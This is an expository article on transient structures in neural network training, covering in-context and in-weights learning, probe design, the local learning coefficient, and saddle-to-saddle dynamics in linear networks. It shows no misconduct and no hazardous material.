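# Transient structures that form and then dissolve during neural network training

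## What a transient structure is and how it is detected

A transient structure is a behaviour or internal mechanism that a neural network acquires during training and later loses, replaces or puts to another use. The network is often still improving at its task when this happens. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the best-known case in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to label handwritten characters. Each input contained labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one. For a stretch of training, the networks found the missing label by looking up a matching example in the input. After much longer training, they relied instead on character-label pairs stored in their weights, and the training loss fell throughout.

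### Networks, heads and strategies

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In each training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far these predictions are from the right answers, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers who study this process save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, each of which is a complete working network. Most of the evidence on transient structures comes from comparing checkpoints.

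A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, as above, images and labels. Its layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier token, then moves information from those tokens in proportion. The grid of these strengths is the head's attention pattern.

Nearly all the work on fading behaviour involves a kind of attention head called an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token B followed token A earlier in the sequence and A now appears again, the head attends back to B (prefix matching) and raises the probability of B as the next token (copying). This rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier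 layer that copies information about each token into the token after it, which lets the induction head find the token that followed A. A set of components that carry out one computation together, like these two heads, is called a circuit.

In-context learning (ICL) is answering from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) is answering from associations that training stored in the weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified a hybrid, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), in which the network uses stored associations to pick among the labels present in the input. Some authors use "in-context learning" more broadly. Olsson and colleagues use it for any improvement in prediction as the context grows, and measure it as the loss on the 500th token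 minus the average loss on the 50th.

A related distinction is between memorising and generalising solutions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines both as ideal Bayesian predictors. One of its settings, which uses balls and urns, shows the difference clearly. Suppose that every training sequence consists of draws from one of two urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 50%. The model is then given a sequence from a new urn with 20% red balls, and the first ten draws contain two reds.

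- The memorising predictor assumes that the sequence must come from an urn it knows. It weighs the two by how well each explains the draws, settles almost entirely on the half-red urn and gives red a probability of about 0.5.
- The generalising predictor treats every mixture of red and other balls as equally likely beforehand. Its estimate is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25, much closer to the truth.

The memorising predictor does better on average on sequences from the two training urns, so a network can lower its training loss by moving towards it. Both predictors use the draws, and a memorising solution can depend heavily on its input. It is memorising because it selects from a fixed list of possibilities. In the character task, Wurgaft and colleagues match the memorising predictor with IWL and the generalising one with ICL.

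### Why the training loss is not enough

The training loss is an average over inputs from the training distribution:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $f$ is the function that the network computes and $\ell$ is the penalty for one prediction. Two functions with the same outputs on the training distribution have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues designed every training sequence so that ICL and IWL gave the same answer. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the label. The context also always included a character of the same class with its label, so the network could copy the label instead. On such data, a network can switch from one strategy to the other while the loss changes only because its predictions become somewhat more confident.

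A structural change sometimes shows up in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues found a bump in the curve at the point where induction heads form. But a bump indicates only when a change happened, and a slow change may not produce one.

Researchers need a probe set, a collection of test inputs on which only one of the competing strategies gives the right answer. Suppose that in training X always has the label 23 and Y always has 24. A probe can swap the labels, so that the context reads X 24, Y 23, and the query is X. ICL copies 24 from the context, while IWL ignores the context and answers 23. On the training sequence X 23, Y 24, with X as the query, both answer 23, so researchers can't tell them apart.

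The table below extends the example to CIWL. Its sequences are shortened from those Singh and colleagues used in 2023, which had eight labelled characters in each context.

| Context | Query | ICL | IWL | CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X 23, Y 24 (as in training) | X | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| X 24, Y 23 (labels swapped) | X | 24 | 23 | 23 |
| X 0, Y 1 (labels replaced) | X | 0 | 23 | guess |
| A 0, B 1 (no match) | X | guess | 23 | guess |
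| A 0, B 23 (right label, wrong character) | X | guess | 23 | 23 |

Swapped labels alone don't distinguish CIWL from plain memorisation, since both give 23, but the rows without a matching character do. Singh and colleagues recognised the hybrid in 2025 because accuracy was barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the context, but high late in training when it was present.

The probes also measure different aspects of ICL. Replaced labels show whether the ability is present at all, because no stored association points to either permitted answer. Swapped labels make the stored answer conflict with the one copied from the context, which shows which strategy dominates. A network can still pass the first test after it has begun to fail the second, so a reported time for the "disappearance" of ICL means little unless the probe is named.

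Probe scores are easy to misread. Guessing yields 50% if scoring allows only the two labels in the context, but one in 1,600 if it allows all the labels of a task with 1,600 classes. Probe inputs also differ from training inputs by design, which may partly explain a low score. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason accuracy on their IWL probe rose so slowly while accuracy on training sequences was 100%. A rise and fall on one fixed probe is better evidence than any single score.

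Transience of this kind also depends on the training data, because it needs two workable strategies. If every context has its own labelling, memorising doesn't help. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes such a set-up, with 200,000 batches of 2,048 contexts and new class vectors for each context, which is far too many vectors for the weights to store.

Where the answers are probabilities or real numbers, and "correct" is a matter of degree, researchers can compare the network's outputs with those of the ideal predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance for this. Write $h$ for the network, $G$ for the generalising predictor, $M$ for the memorising one and $d$ for a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. Then

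$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)} + 1\right)$$

The value is 0 when the network's predictions match $G$ and 1 when they match $M$. It is a relative measure, so a network that resembles neither predictor can still have any value in between. The absolute distances therefore need checking too.

For language models that learn from ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the competing strategies, and probe sets cover only the behaviours that someone thought to test. One response is to search the network's internal activity directly. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this with a crosscoder, a tool that fits one shared dictionary of features to several checkpoints to show which features appear, persist or vanish. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of feature-level count and reports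 that features in two small language models emerge, die and reorganise at a rate about 40 times higher in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Such a count detects turnover but does not show what a vanished feature did for the model.

### Three meanings of "dissolve"

When a paper reports that a structure dissolved, "dissolved" may describe the output, the circuit that produces it, or the function that the circuit performs.

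**The behaviour fades from the output.** Tracking probe accuracy across checkpoints is enough to establish this, as is tracking error on new tasks when the answers are numbers. Neither measurement shows what happened inside the network, because a mechanism may keep working as before while another outweighs it in the output. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, give an example in which there is no circuit to lose, because their models adjust only how much each of a fixed set of features contributes. As the number of training examples grows, the models first learn simple terms that together approximate a rule for any task, and then more intricate terms that fit the particular tasks in the training set. Error on the training tasks falls steadily, while error on new tasks falls and then rises. The simple terms are still present at the end,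 masked by the later ones.

Evidence that a circuit has been dismantled has to come from the weights or the attention patterns. A head that used to attend to the previous token may now attend elsewhere, or the weights behind one step of the computation may have shrunk to zero. Attention patterns can mislead, because a head may attend to a token without affecting the answer. Researchers therefore use ablation, in which they disable a component of a finished checkpoint and measure what changes. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers and found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

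Once accuracy on the ICL probe has fallen to chance, ablating a head can hardly lower it further, so a null result on that probe is uninformative. To show that a circuit no longer does anything, researchers must also test the effect of ablating its parts on other inputs, especially training data.

**The circuit survives in another role.** If a late ablation still does damage on those other inputs, the component still has a function, though perhaps a new one. Swapping weights between checkpoints helps to determine whether the function has changed. The researcher replaces only one layer's weights in an earlier checkpoint with that layer's weights from the end of training. If the earlier behaviour is unchanged, the layer already had its final function at that checkpoint, and the change of strategy must lie in some other layer. Singh and colleagues applied this test in 2025 and concluded that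 the induction heads in the second layer outlast ICL and become part of CIWL. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because two layers may have changed together, so that each still performs its original function but only when combined with the other layer from the same checkpoint.

### Three versions of "simple before complex"

A common claim is that networks acquire simpler structure earlier in training and more complex structure later. An influential source is *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches of data. They split the idea into a claim about what the network learns first and a claim about what it retains. A third version concerns the network as a whole, and the three should be kept separate.

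According to *the order version*, the simpler of two structures appears first. A case in which the more complex structure appears first would contradict it, provided that one measure of complexity applies to both. Choosing that measure is difficult. Nakkiran and colleagues do not propose a general measure and ask only how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain.

*The no-decrease version* holds that the complexity of the whole network never falls during training. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes such a pattern in networks that start from very small weights, where complexity appears to rise in stages. A measured drop in complexity from one checkpoint to a later one would contradict this version, regardless of which structures were present.

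*The retention version* holds that the network keeps its earlier structure and builds on it. Nakkiran and colleagues give this a testable form. Let $F_t$ be the network's prediction after $t$ steps, $L$ the prediction of a simple classifier and $Y$ the true label. The part of the network's success that the simple classifier accounts for is

$$\mu_Y(F_t; L) = I(F_t; Y) - I(F_t; Y \mid L)$$

where $I(F_t;Y)$ is the information that the prediction carries about the label, and $I(F_t;Y \mid L)$ is what it adds for someone who already knows $L$. If the network forgot the simple classifier, $\mu_Y$ would shrink as training continued, and that would contradict retention of the behaviour. Retention of a mechanism is a different matter. A fall in probe accuracy does not contradict it, and neither does a circuit that survives in another role; one would have to show that the circuit had been dismantled.

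### Two explanations

According to the loss–complexity account in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), training balances accuracy against complexity, and this balance shifts over time, so a simple but less accurate solution comes first and a more complex, more accurate one replaces it. The account is based on an idea from Bayesian statistics, where the preferred solution is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines loss with a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient (LLC).

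The dynamical account explains transient structures by the path that gradient descent takes. Some structures form faster than others, some share parts, and training slows near saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Singh and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 in which ICL appears because it is quick to learn and shares parts with CIWL, then fades because the two compete and CIWL does better in the long run.

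## Small autoencoders and the loss–complexity explanation

The loss–complexity account takes its central formula from singular learning theory, an extension of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings compute the same function. The formula is a theorem for Bayesian inference but a conjecture for networks trained by gradient descent. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested it on an autoencoder with 18 parameters, small enough to work out many of the competing solutions exactly.

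### How the favoured solution changes with more data

Bayesian inference does not settle on one set of weights but spreads probability over all of them. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, the plausibility of each parameter setting $w$ before any data. After $n$ samples it multiplies the prior by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on those samples. The posterior weight of a region $U$ is its share of the total over the whole parameter space $W$:

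$$p_n(U) = \frac{Z_n(U)}{Z_n(W)}, \qquad Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The free energy of the region is $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight.

Two things determine the free energy: how low the loss gets in the region, and how much room there is near the lowest point. Let $u$ be the setting with the lowest loss in $U$. Settings whose loss is higher by much more than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing to the integral. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(u)}$ times the volume of settings whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum. For large $n$ this volume shrinks like $n^{-\lambda}$, apart from factors that change more slowly, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

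$$F_n(U) = nL_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n + \text{lower-order terms}$$

The lower-order terms include a multiple of $\log\log n$ and a roughly constant term that depends partly on the prior.

Now take two solutions, a simple one $u$ with the higher loss and a complex one $v$ with the higher LLC. If their lower-order terms cancel, the difference in free energy is

$$F_n(U) - F_n(V) = n(L_u - L_v) - (\lambda_v - \lambda_u)\log n$$

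The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so the loss term wins in the end. The posterior moves from $u$ to $v$ once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\lambda_v - \lambda_u}{L_u - L_v}$$

Suppose the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 2,000, and the switch happens near $n = 19{,}800$. If the loss gap is 0.001 instead, the switch happens near $n = 248{,}000$, so a gap ten times smaller requires more than twelve times as many samples. The change is also abrupt. In the first example, at 10,000 samples, the free energies differ by about 84 in favour of $u$, which makes its region $e^{84}$ times as probable as that of $v$. At 30,000 samples, they differ by about 94 in favour of $v$.

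If $v$ has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, it is favoured from the start and no switch occurs. In this simplified form, the account therefore explains only transitions that increase complexity. Transitions that lower complexity, such as the loss of memorisation in modular arithmetic, would have to come from the lower-order terms.

### What the LLC measures

The exponent is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter. If the loss is $w^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The LLCs are the exponents, 1/2 and 1/4. Tightening the tolerance from 1 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval for $w^2$ from 2 to 0.02, but the interval for $w^4$ only from 2 to 0.2. As data accumulate and the tolerance $1/n$ tightens, the flatter minimum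 keeps more of its volume, so its complexity penalty is smaller.

Steepness alone doesn't affect the exponent. A loss of $100w^2$ also has an LLC of 1/2, because the factor of 100 changes only the constant in front. In a model with many parameters, each ordinary bowl-shaped direction adds 1/2 and each completely flat direction adds nothing, so a model with no degeneracy has an LLC of half its parameter count. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) also describe the LLC as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when an already small error tolerance is halved.

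Complexity, as the LLC measures it, depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table, at $w = 0$, has an LLC of 1/16 because the squared error there rises only as $w^{16}$. The identity function, at $w = 1$, has an LLC of 1/2, so by this measure the random table is simpler. Lau and colleagues admit that the example feels contrived, and they suspect that in real networks the LLC tracks something less dependent on the model. Until someone shows that, finding that low-LLC structure forms first does not establish that a person would call that structure simple.

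### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume near a minimum directly when there are millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near a checkpoint $w^*$ and measure how much worse they are. The sampling density is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

and the estimate is the scaled average rise in loss:

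$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right)$$

The factor $\beta$ flattens the density so that the samples spread out, and $\gamma$ keeps them near the checkpoint. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step follows the gradient on a small random batch, with an added pull back towards $w^*$ and Gaussian noise. The noise tends to raise the loss, and the gradient steps lower it. Where the loss is flat around $w^*$, the parameters can move far without raising it much, so the estimate is low. Without the pull, the average rise in loss in the one-parameter examples is $1/(2n\beta)$ for $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ for $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

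Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose LLCs are known from theory, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. For most networks the true LLC is unknown, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a context. The estimate also depends on how well the sampler works. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for local samplers and notes that researchers already use LLC estimates on language models with 100 million parameters.

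A more serious problem for transient structures is that the definition assumes $w^*$ is a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. The sampler may therefore drift downhill. If it drifts far enough, the average loss drops below $L_n(w^*)$ and the estimate turns negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. A smaller drift is harder to spot because it lowers the estimate without making it negative.

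Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates in this way at their most degenerate solutions. For a separate set of measurements, they chose the step size by hand for each group of solutions, ran ten sampling chains at each solution, and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. These adjustments work when researchers know which solution they are measuring. For checkpoints along a training run, they used one fixed set of sampler settings, and they rely on those estimates only to order the solutions.

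### Polygons in a six-input autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. The one Chen and colleagues studied has six inputs and six outputs, with only two numbers in between. In each sample a single input is active, with a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest are zero. The network computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in a plane and stands for one input. When input $i$ has the value $x$, output $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(x\,W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)$. Two arrows less than 90° apart have a positive product, so an active input can leak into its neighbour's output.

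Four arrows of length 1 at right angles avoid this leakage. With zero biases, the network reproduces four of the inputs perfectly and does not represent the other two. A regular pentagon represents a fifth input but makes the other four less accurate. Its arrows are 72° apart and 1.17 long, with biases of −0.28. An input of 1 then produces about 1.09 at its own output and 0.14 at each neighbour. The negative bias reduces the leakage, and the longer arrows offset its effect on the correct output.

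These polygons, and a hexagon that represents all six inputs, are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training can linger. They also have variants, marked with plus and minus signs. Each plus sign marks an input that has no arrow and a constant output of 1/12, the average value of that input. Each minus sign marks a corner whose output is switched off by a large negative bias.

| Solution | Shape | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC |
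|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4^{++-}$ | square, one corner off, two constant outputs | 0.153 | unknown | 4.1 |
| $4^{+}$ | square, one constant output | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 |
| $5$ | pentagon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| $5^{+}$ | pentagon, one constant output | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| $6$ | hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Each exact LLC here is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss. At the hexagon, moving in any of the other 17 directions does, so its LLC is 17/2, or 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary without effect, which removes three more directions and gives an LLC of 14/2, or 7. The estimates are less precise, with standard deviations from about 0.6 to 1.5, and they are higher for $5^+$ than for the hexagon, although the exact values are equal.

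In one typical training run, the network moved from $4^{++-}$ to $4^+$ and then to the pentagon, with a long plateau in the loss at each and a sudden drop between them. Other runs passed through squares with more corners switched off, and some went on from the pentagon to $5^+$. The estimated LLC rose in steps, jumping each time the loss dropped.

These solutions are transient in the sense used here. When the pentagon replaces the square, the network can no longer reconstruct four inputs perfectly, so the error measured on those inputs alone would rise while the overall loss fell. Part of the older structure remains, because the network still represents the same four inputs, but it has turned and lengthened their arrows to make room for a fifth.

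The runs are weaker evidence about which solutions come first, because Chen and colleagues chose low-complexity starting points for both sets. They started 30 runs from a slightly noisy square to see more transitions, and even so fewer than ten showed one. They started another 400 from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$, where the theory already favours simple, high-loss solutions. The choice of starting point doesn't undermine the finding that complexity then rose each time the loss dropped.

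Chen and colleagues tested the Bayesian part of the explanation by drawing samples from the posterior at different values of $n$, with ten datasets for each value. They sorted the samples by the number of corners and of positive biases. The pentagon and the hexagon differ by 0.02055 in loss and 1.5 in LLC. Their formula for the switch between the two also includes a constant of 2.75, which comes from the prior and penalises the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases. It predicts a switch at $n = 601$, and in the samples the hexagon became more common than the pentagon between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$.

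The agreement is good, but it depends on the lower-order terms. Without the constant, the rule $n/\log n > 1.5/0.02055$ puts the switch near 445, well before the observed one. The published likelihood also contains a factor of one half that the loss lacks. Including it would move the prediction to about 1,320, so the match holds only if the sampler used the loss without the factor.

Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch they confirmed closely in the posterior. Most of the moves they did see in training would correspond to posterior switches at small $n$. For example, the formula puts the switch from $4^+$ to the pentagon at about $n = 380$, and they warn against relying much on either the formula or their classification of the posterior samples when $n$ is below 400.

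The move from the pentagon to $5^+$ is also awkward because gradient descent made it with fewer samples than the formula predicts. With the exact values in the table, the formula puts the switch near $n = 1{,}600$, but the training runs used only 1,000 samples. At that sample size, the posterior still gives the pentagon about 30 times the weight of $5^+$.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose something looser than a match in timing. Their "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size $n$. They judge all the observed moves consistent with this, except two early ones where the analysis is inconclusive. The requirement is fairly weak. If we ignore the constants, any move that lowers the loss and raises the LLC has a Bayesian counterpart at some $n$, so the hypothesis mainly rules out moves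 that lower both.

### Samples in the theory, gradient steps in training

In the free energy formula, the balance between loss and complexity shifts as the number of samples, $n$, grows, because the same difference in loss counts for more. During the autoencoder's training, $n$ stayed at 1,000 while the number of gradient steps increased, reaching about 225,000 in the runs that began at a square. To explain transience in trained networks, the account has to treat steps as if they were samples, and no theorem justifies this.

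Researchers who use the theory acknowledge that its link to SGD is unproven. Lau and colleagues write that the LLC's role in shaping what a model learns is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect that it extends to SGD. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, concede "many differences" between Bayesian learning and SGD and treat the Bayesian process as an analogy. Carroll and colleagues, who apply the formula to transformers, appeal to an unknown principle of "dynamic" selection that resembles the Bayesian one. In January 2026, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still called the link to SGD conjectural.

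The best theoretical reason to expect a link is that SGD resembles a sampler. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that SGLD, which does sample from a posterior, is SGD with a different source of noise. In SGLD the noise is independent of the data, whereas in SGD it comes from the choice of batch. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which this difference does not matter: small steps, batches much smaller than the dataset, and gradient noise that varies slowly across parameter space. SGD then settles into a tempered posterior, whose temperature determines how strongly it favours low loss. The learning rate, batch size and dataset size set this temperature. A higher temperature acts like having fewer samples, so it should favour solutions with a lower LLC.

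Some evidence supports that prediction. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on small photographs and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most of these runs, so differences in fit cannot easily explain the result.

But a tempered posterior is the equilibrium SGD reaches if it runs for long enough. If the dataset, batch size and learning rate are fixed, the temperature and the balance between loss and complexity stay the same throughout training. A sequence of plateaus would therefore have to occur before SGD reaches equilibrium, and the equilibrium formula does not describe that period. Lowering the learning rate during training would lower the temperature and shift the balance in the right direction, but Chen and colleagues report a single learning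 rate of 0.005.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) comes closer to supporting the account because it analyses movement instead of the final distribution. It shows that SGLD with a small learning rate is pulled from less degenerate regions towards more degenerate ones, and that the pull grows without limit close to them. Noisy training therefore directly favours low complexity. According to the paper, there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer degenerate solutions. However, the result concerns movement among solutions with equally low loss, so it does not show how this preference is traded against a difference in loss. The theory also requires a kind of smoothness that rules out ReLU, and the autoencoder's own loss is not smooth enough at its squares, where most of the observed transitions begin.

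The missing move to the hexagon points to a second gap, between a solution's posterior weight and whether training can reach it. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) treats SGD as a modified Bayesian sampler whose distribution must be corrected for which regions are accessible. Chen and colleagues likewise allow that two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier. Their posterior sampler had this problem at $n = 4{,}000$, where most of its chains started at $5^+$ and rarely escaped, although the hexagon has a lower loss and the same LLC.

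The autoencoder's formula suggests a more specific obstacle for SGD. When the pentagon's sixth arrow is short and its bias clearly negative, every output that depends on them is zero for every sample. The gradient with respect to the arrow's two coordinates and its bias is then zero on every batch, and so is the batch noise. SGD therefore doesn't move these three parameters, while SGLD, which adds independent noise, keeps moving them and may eventually make them useful. If this explains why training stalls, the flat directions that give the pentagon its low LLC also keep SGD there, for a reason unrelated to posterior weight.

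Chen and colleagues' strongest argument for the loss–complexity account is that the same polygons explain both where the posterior concentrates and where training plateaus. They expect this because the critical points of a loss function shape both the downhill paths on it and the posterior built from it. But this reason doesn't require free energy to guide training, since any descent slows down near a critical point and reaches solutions of lower loss later. The loss–complexity account is then needed only to explain why the LLC rises at each step.

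Training without noise can test whether the loss–complexity explanation is needed. Gradient descent on the full dataset corresponds to zero temperature, where the tempered posterior puts all its weight on the lowest loss and none on simplicity. If such training still stays near simple solutions for a time before moving to complex ones, the path of descent is enough to produce the pattern.

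## Linear networks, where gradient descent alone produces transience

Linear networks provide a noise-free test of this kind. Their layers only multiply and add, with no nonlinear step such as ReLU in between, and under suitable assumptions their training can be solved exactly. Two of these solutions contain transient structures, and neither involves sampling or a posterior. In the first, a network learning facts about animals and plants starts to predict something false and later corrects it. In the second, a network relies on one input feature for a while and then stops using it.

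### From one saddle to the next

A two-layer linear network computes $W^2W^1x$. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can express, but it changes how the network learns. Take one component of the function, with weight $c$ in the first layer and $d$ in the second, so that its overall strength is $a = cd$. Let $s$ be the strength that fits the data. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

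$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = d\,(s - cd), \qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt} = c\,(s - cd)$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The weight in each layer multiplies the rate of change in the other. If both weights start near zero, both change slowly, however large the error. Small initial weights stay roughly equal, and with $c = d$ the two equations combine into $\tau\,da/dt = 2a(s-a)$. The solution is

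$$a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

where $a_0$ is the initial strength. The curve is S-shaped: the component stays tiny for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at $s$. It reaches half its final strength at $t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/a_0 - 1)$, so a component twice as strong needs only about half the time.

Growth stops at $a = 0$ and at $a = s$, so the gradient is zero when every component has one of these two values. Such a point is a saddle if a useful component is at zero, because strengthening that component would lower the loss. A network with tiny initial weights therefore starts near a saddle, learns the strongest component, and stays near the next saddle until the second component has grown. This is called saddle-to-saddle learning, and its loss curve has plateaus separated by sudden drops.

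Small initial weights are essential. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that a very wide linear network with large initial weights starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, while one with small initial weights starts close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. They conjectured that gradient descent from small initial weights visits a series of saddles of increasing rank, where rank is the number of independent components in the network's function. They proved this only for the path between the first two saddles.

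The growth law also assumes uncorrelated inputs and components that do not mix at the start. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) reports that the same curve is a reasonable approximation for linear networks that start from random weights. The curve also fitted nonlinear networks on the same task, although according to the paper this probably depends on the problem.

### False properties in a deep linear network

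Young children sometimes believe things they were never taught and could not have observed, such as that worms have bones. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used the growth law to explain how such beliefs can arise and disappear while the learner's experience stays the same.

Their network receives an item and predicts its properties. One of their training sets contains a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals share the ability to move, and each item has a property of its own, such as the canary's ability to fly. A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into components. The strongest component is shared by all four items, and the next separates the animals from the plants. Of the two weaker components, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak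 from the rose.

The network's prediction that a salmon can fly is a sum over these components. If a true property scores 1 and a false one 0, the first component contributes 0.25, because one item in four can fly. The animal–plant component adds another 0.25, which brings the total to 0.5, the share of animals that can fly. The bird–fish component contributes −0.5 and cancels the error, but the network learns it later, so the prediction rises well above zero before falling back.

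A smaller example with two components shows the timing. Their strengths both start at 0.01 and should end at 4 and 2. The output for one property is 0.25 times the first component's current strength minus 0.5 times the second's, so it should end at $0.25 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$.

| Time | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\tau$ | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $\tau$ | 3.53 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
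| $1.5\tau$ | 3.99 | 1.34 | 0.33 |
| $2\tau$ | 4.00 | 1.87 | 0.06 |
| $3\tau$ | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The first component reaches half its strength at $0.75\tau$ and the second at $1.32\tau$, and the false output peaks between those times. Both components only grow, so the false output disappears although nothing inside the network is dismantled. An ablation would confirm that the first component, which caused the error, still contributes to the output, because removing it from the finished network would change the output from 0 to −1.

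Gradient descent lowers the total error, which can fall even as this one prediction gets worse. Summed over all items and properties, the squared error due to these two components falls from 19.9 at the start to 2.7 at $t = \tau$, while the squared error on the false property rises from almost nothing to 0.44. Saxe and colleagues point out that the total never rises, so the training loss doesn't reveal the mistake.

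They also proved that a shallow network, with a single weight matrix, never makes such mistakes. Its components approach their final strengths together, each in proportion to $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, so in the example the two contributions cancel throughout. The deep network ends with the same function but produces the false output along the way. This contrast alone doesn't rule out the loss–complexity account, since a shallow linear network has the same LLC everywhere and therefore no complexity to trade against loss. The effect of the initial weights is harder for that account to explain, because the free energy formula has no term for where training starts. If both components start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the second lags further behind the first, and the false output climbs to about 0.92.

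The growth law orders components by strength and has no preference for simplicity, since each component adds one to the rank. Broad distinctions come first in the animal data because many properties vary with them, which makes their components strong. Saxe and colleagues constructed other data in which the members of different narrow categories are so dissimilar that the narrow distinctions have the stronger components, and a deep linear network would learn those distinctions first.

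A measure of the network's internal representation can rise and fall in a similar way. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies a score called abstraction, which increases as an "interaction" component becomes weaker relative to a "shape" component. The paper proves that, in one regime, the score rises above its final value, peaks once and then falls back. Researchers comparing two checkpoints after the peak would see the representation getting worse, even though training was proceeding normally.

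### Coordinates that switch off again

Under the growth law, a component below its target never shrinks, because each component learns independently of the others. Correlated inputs remove this independence, so a feature may be useful only because it substitutes for others that the network has not yet learned to use.

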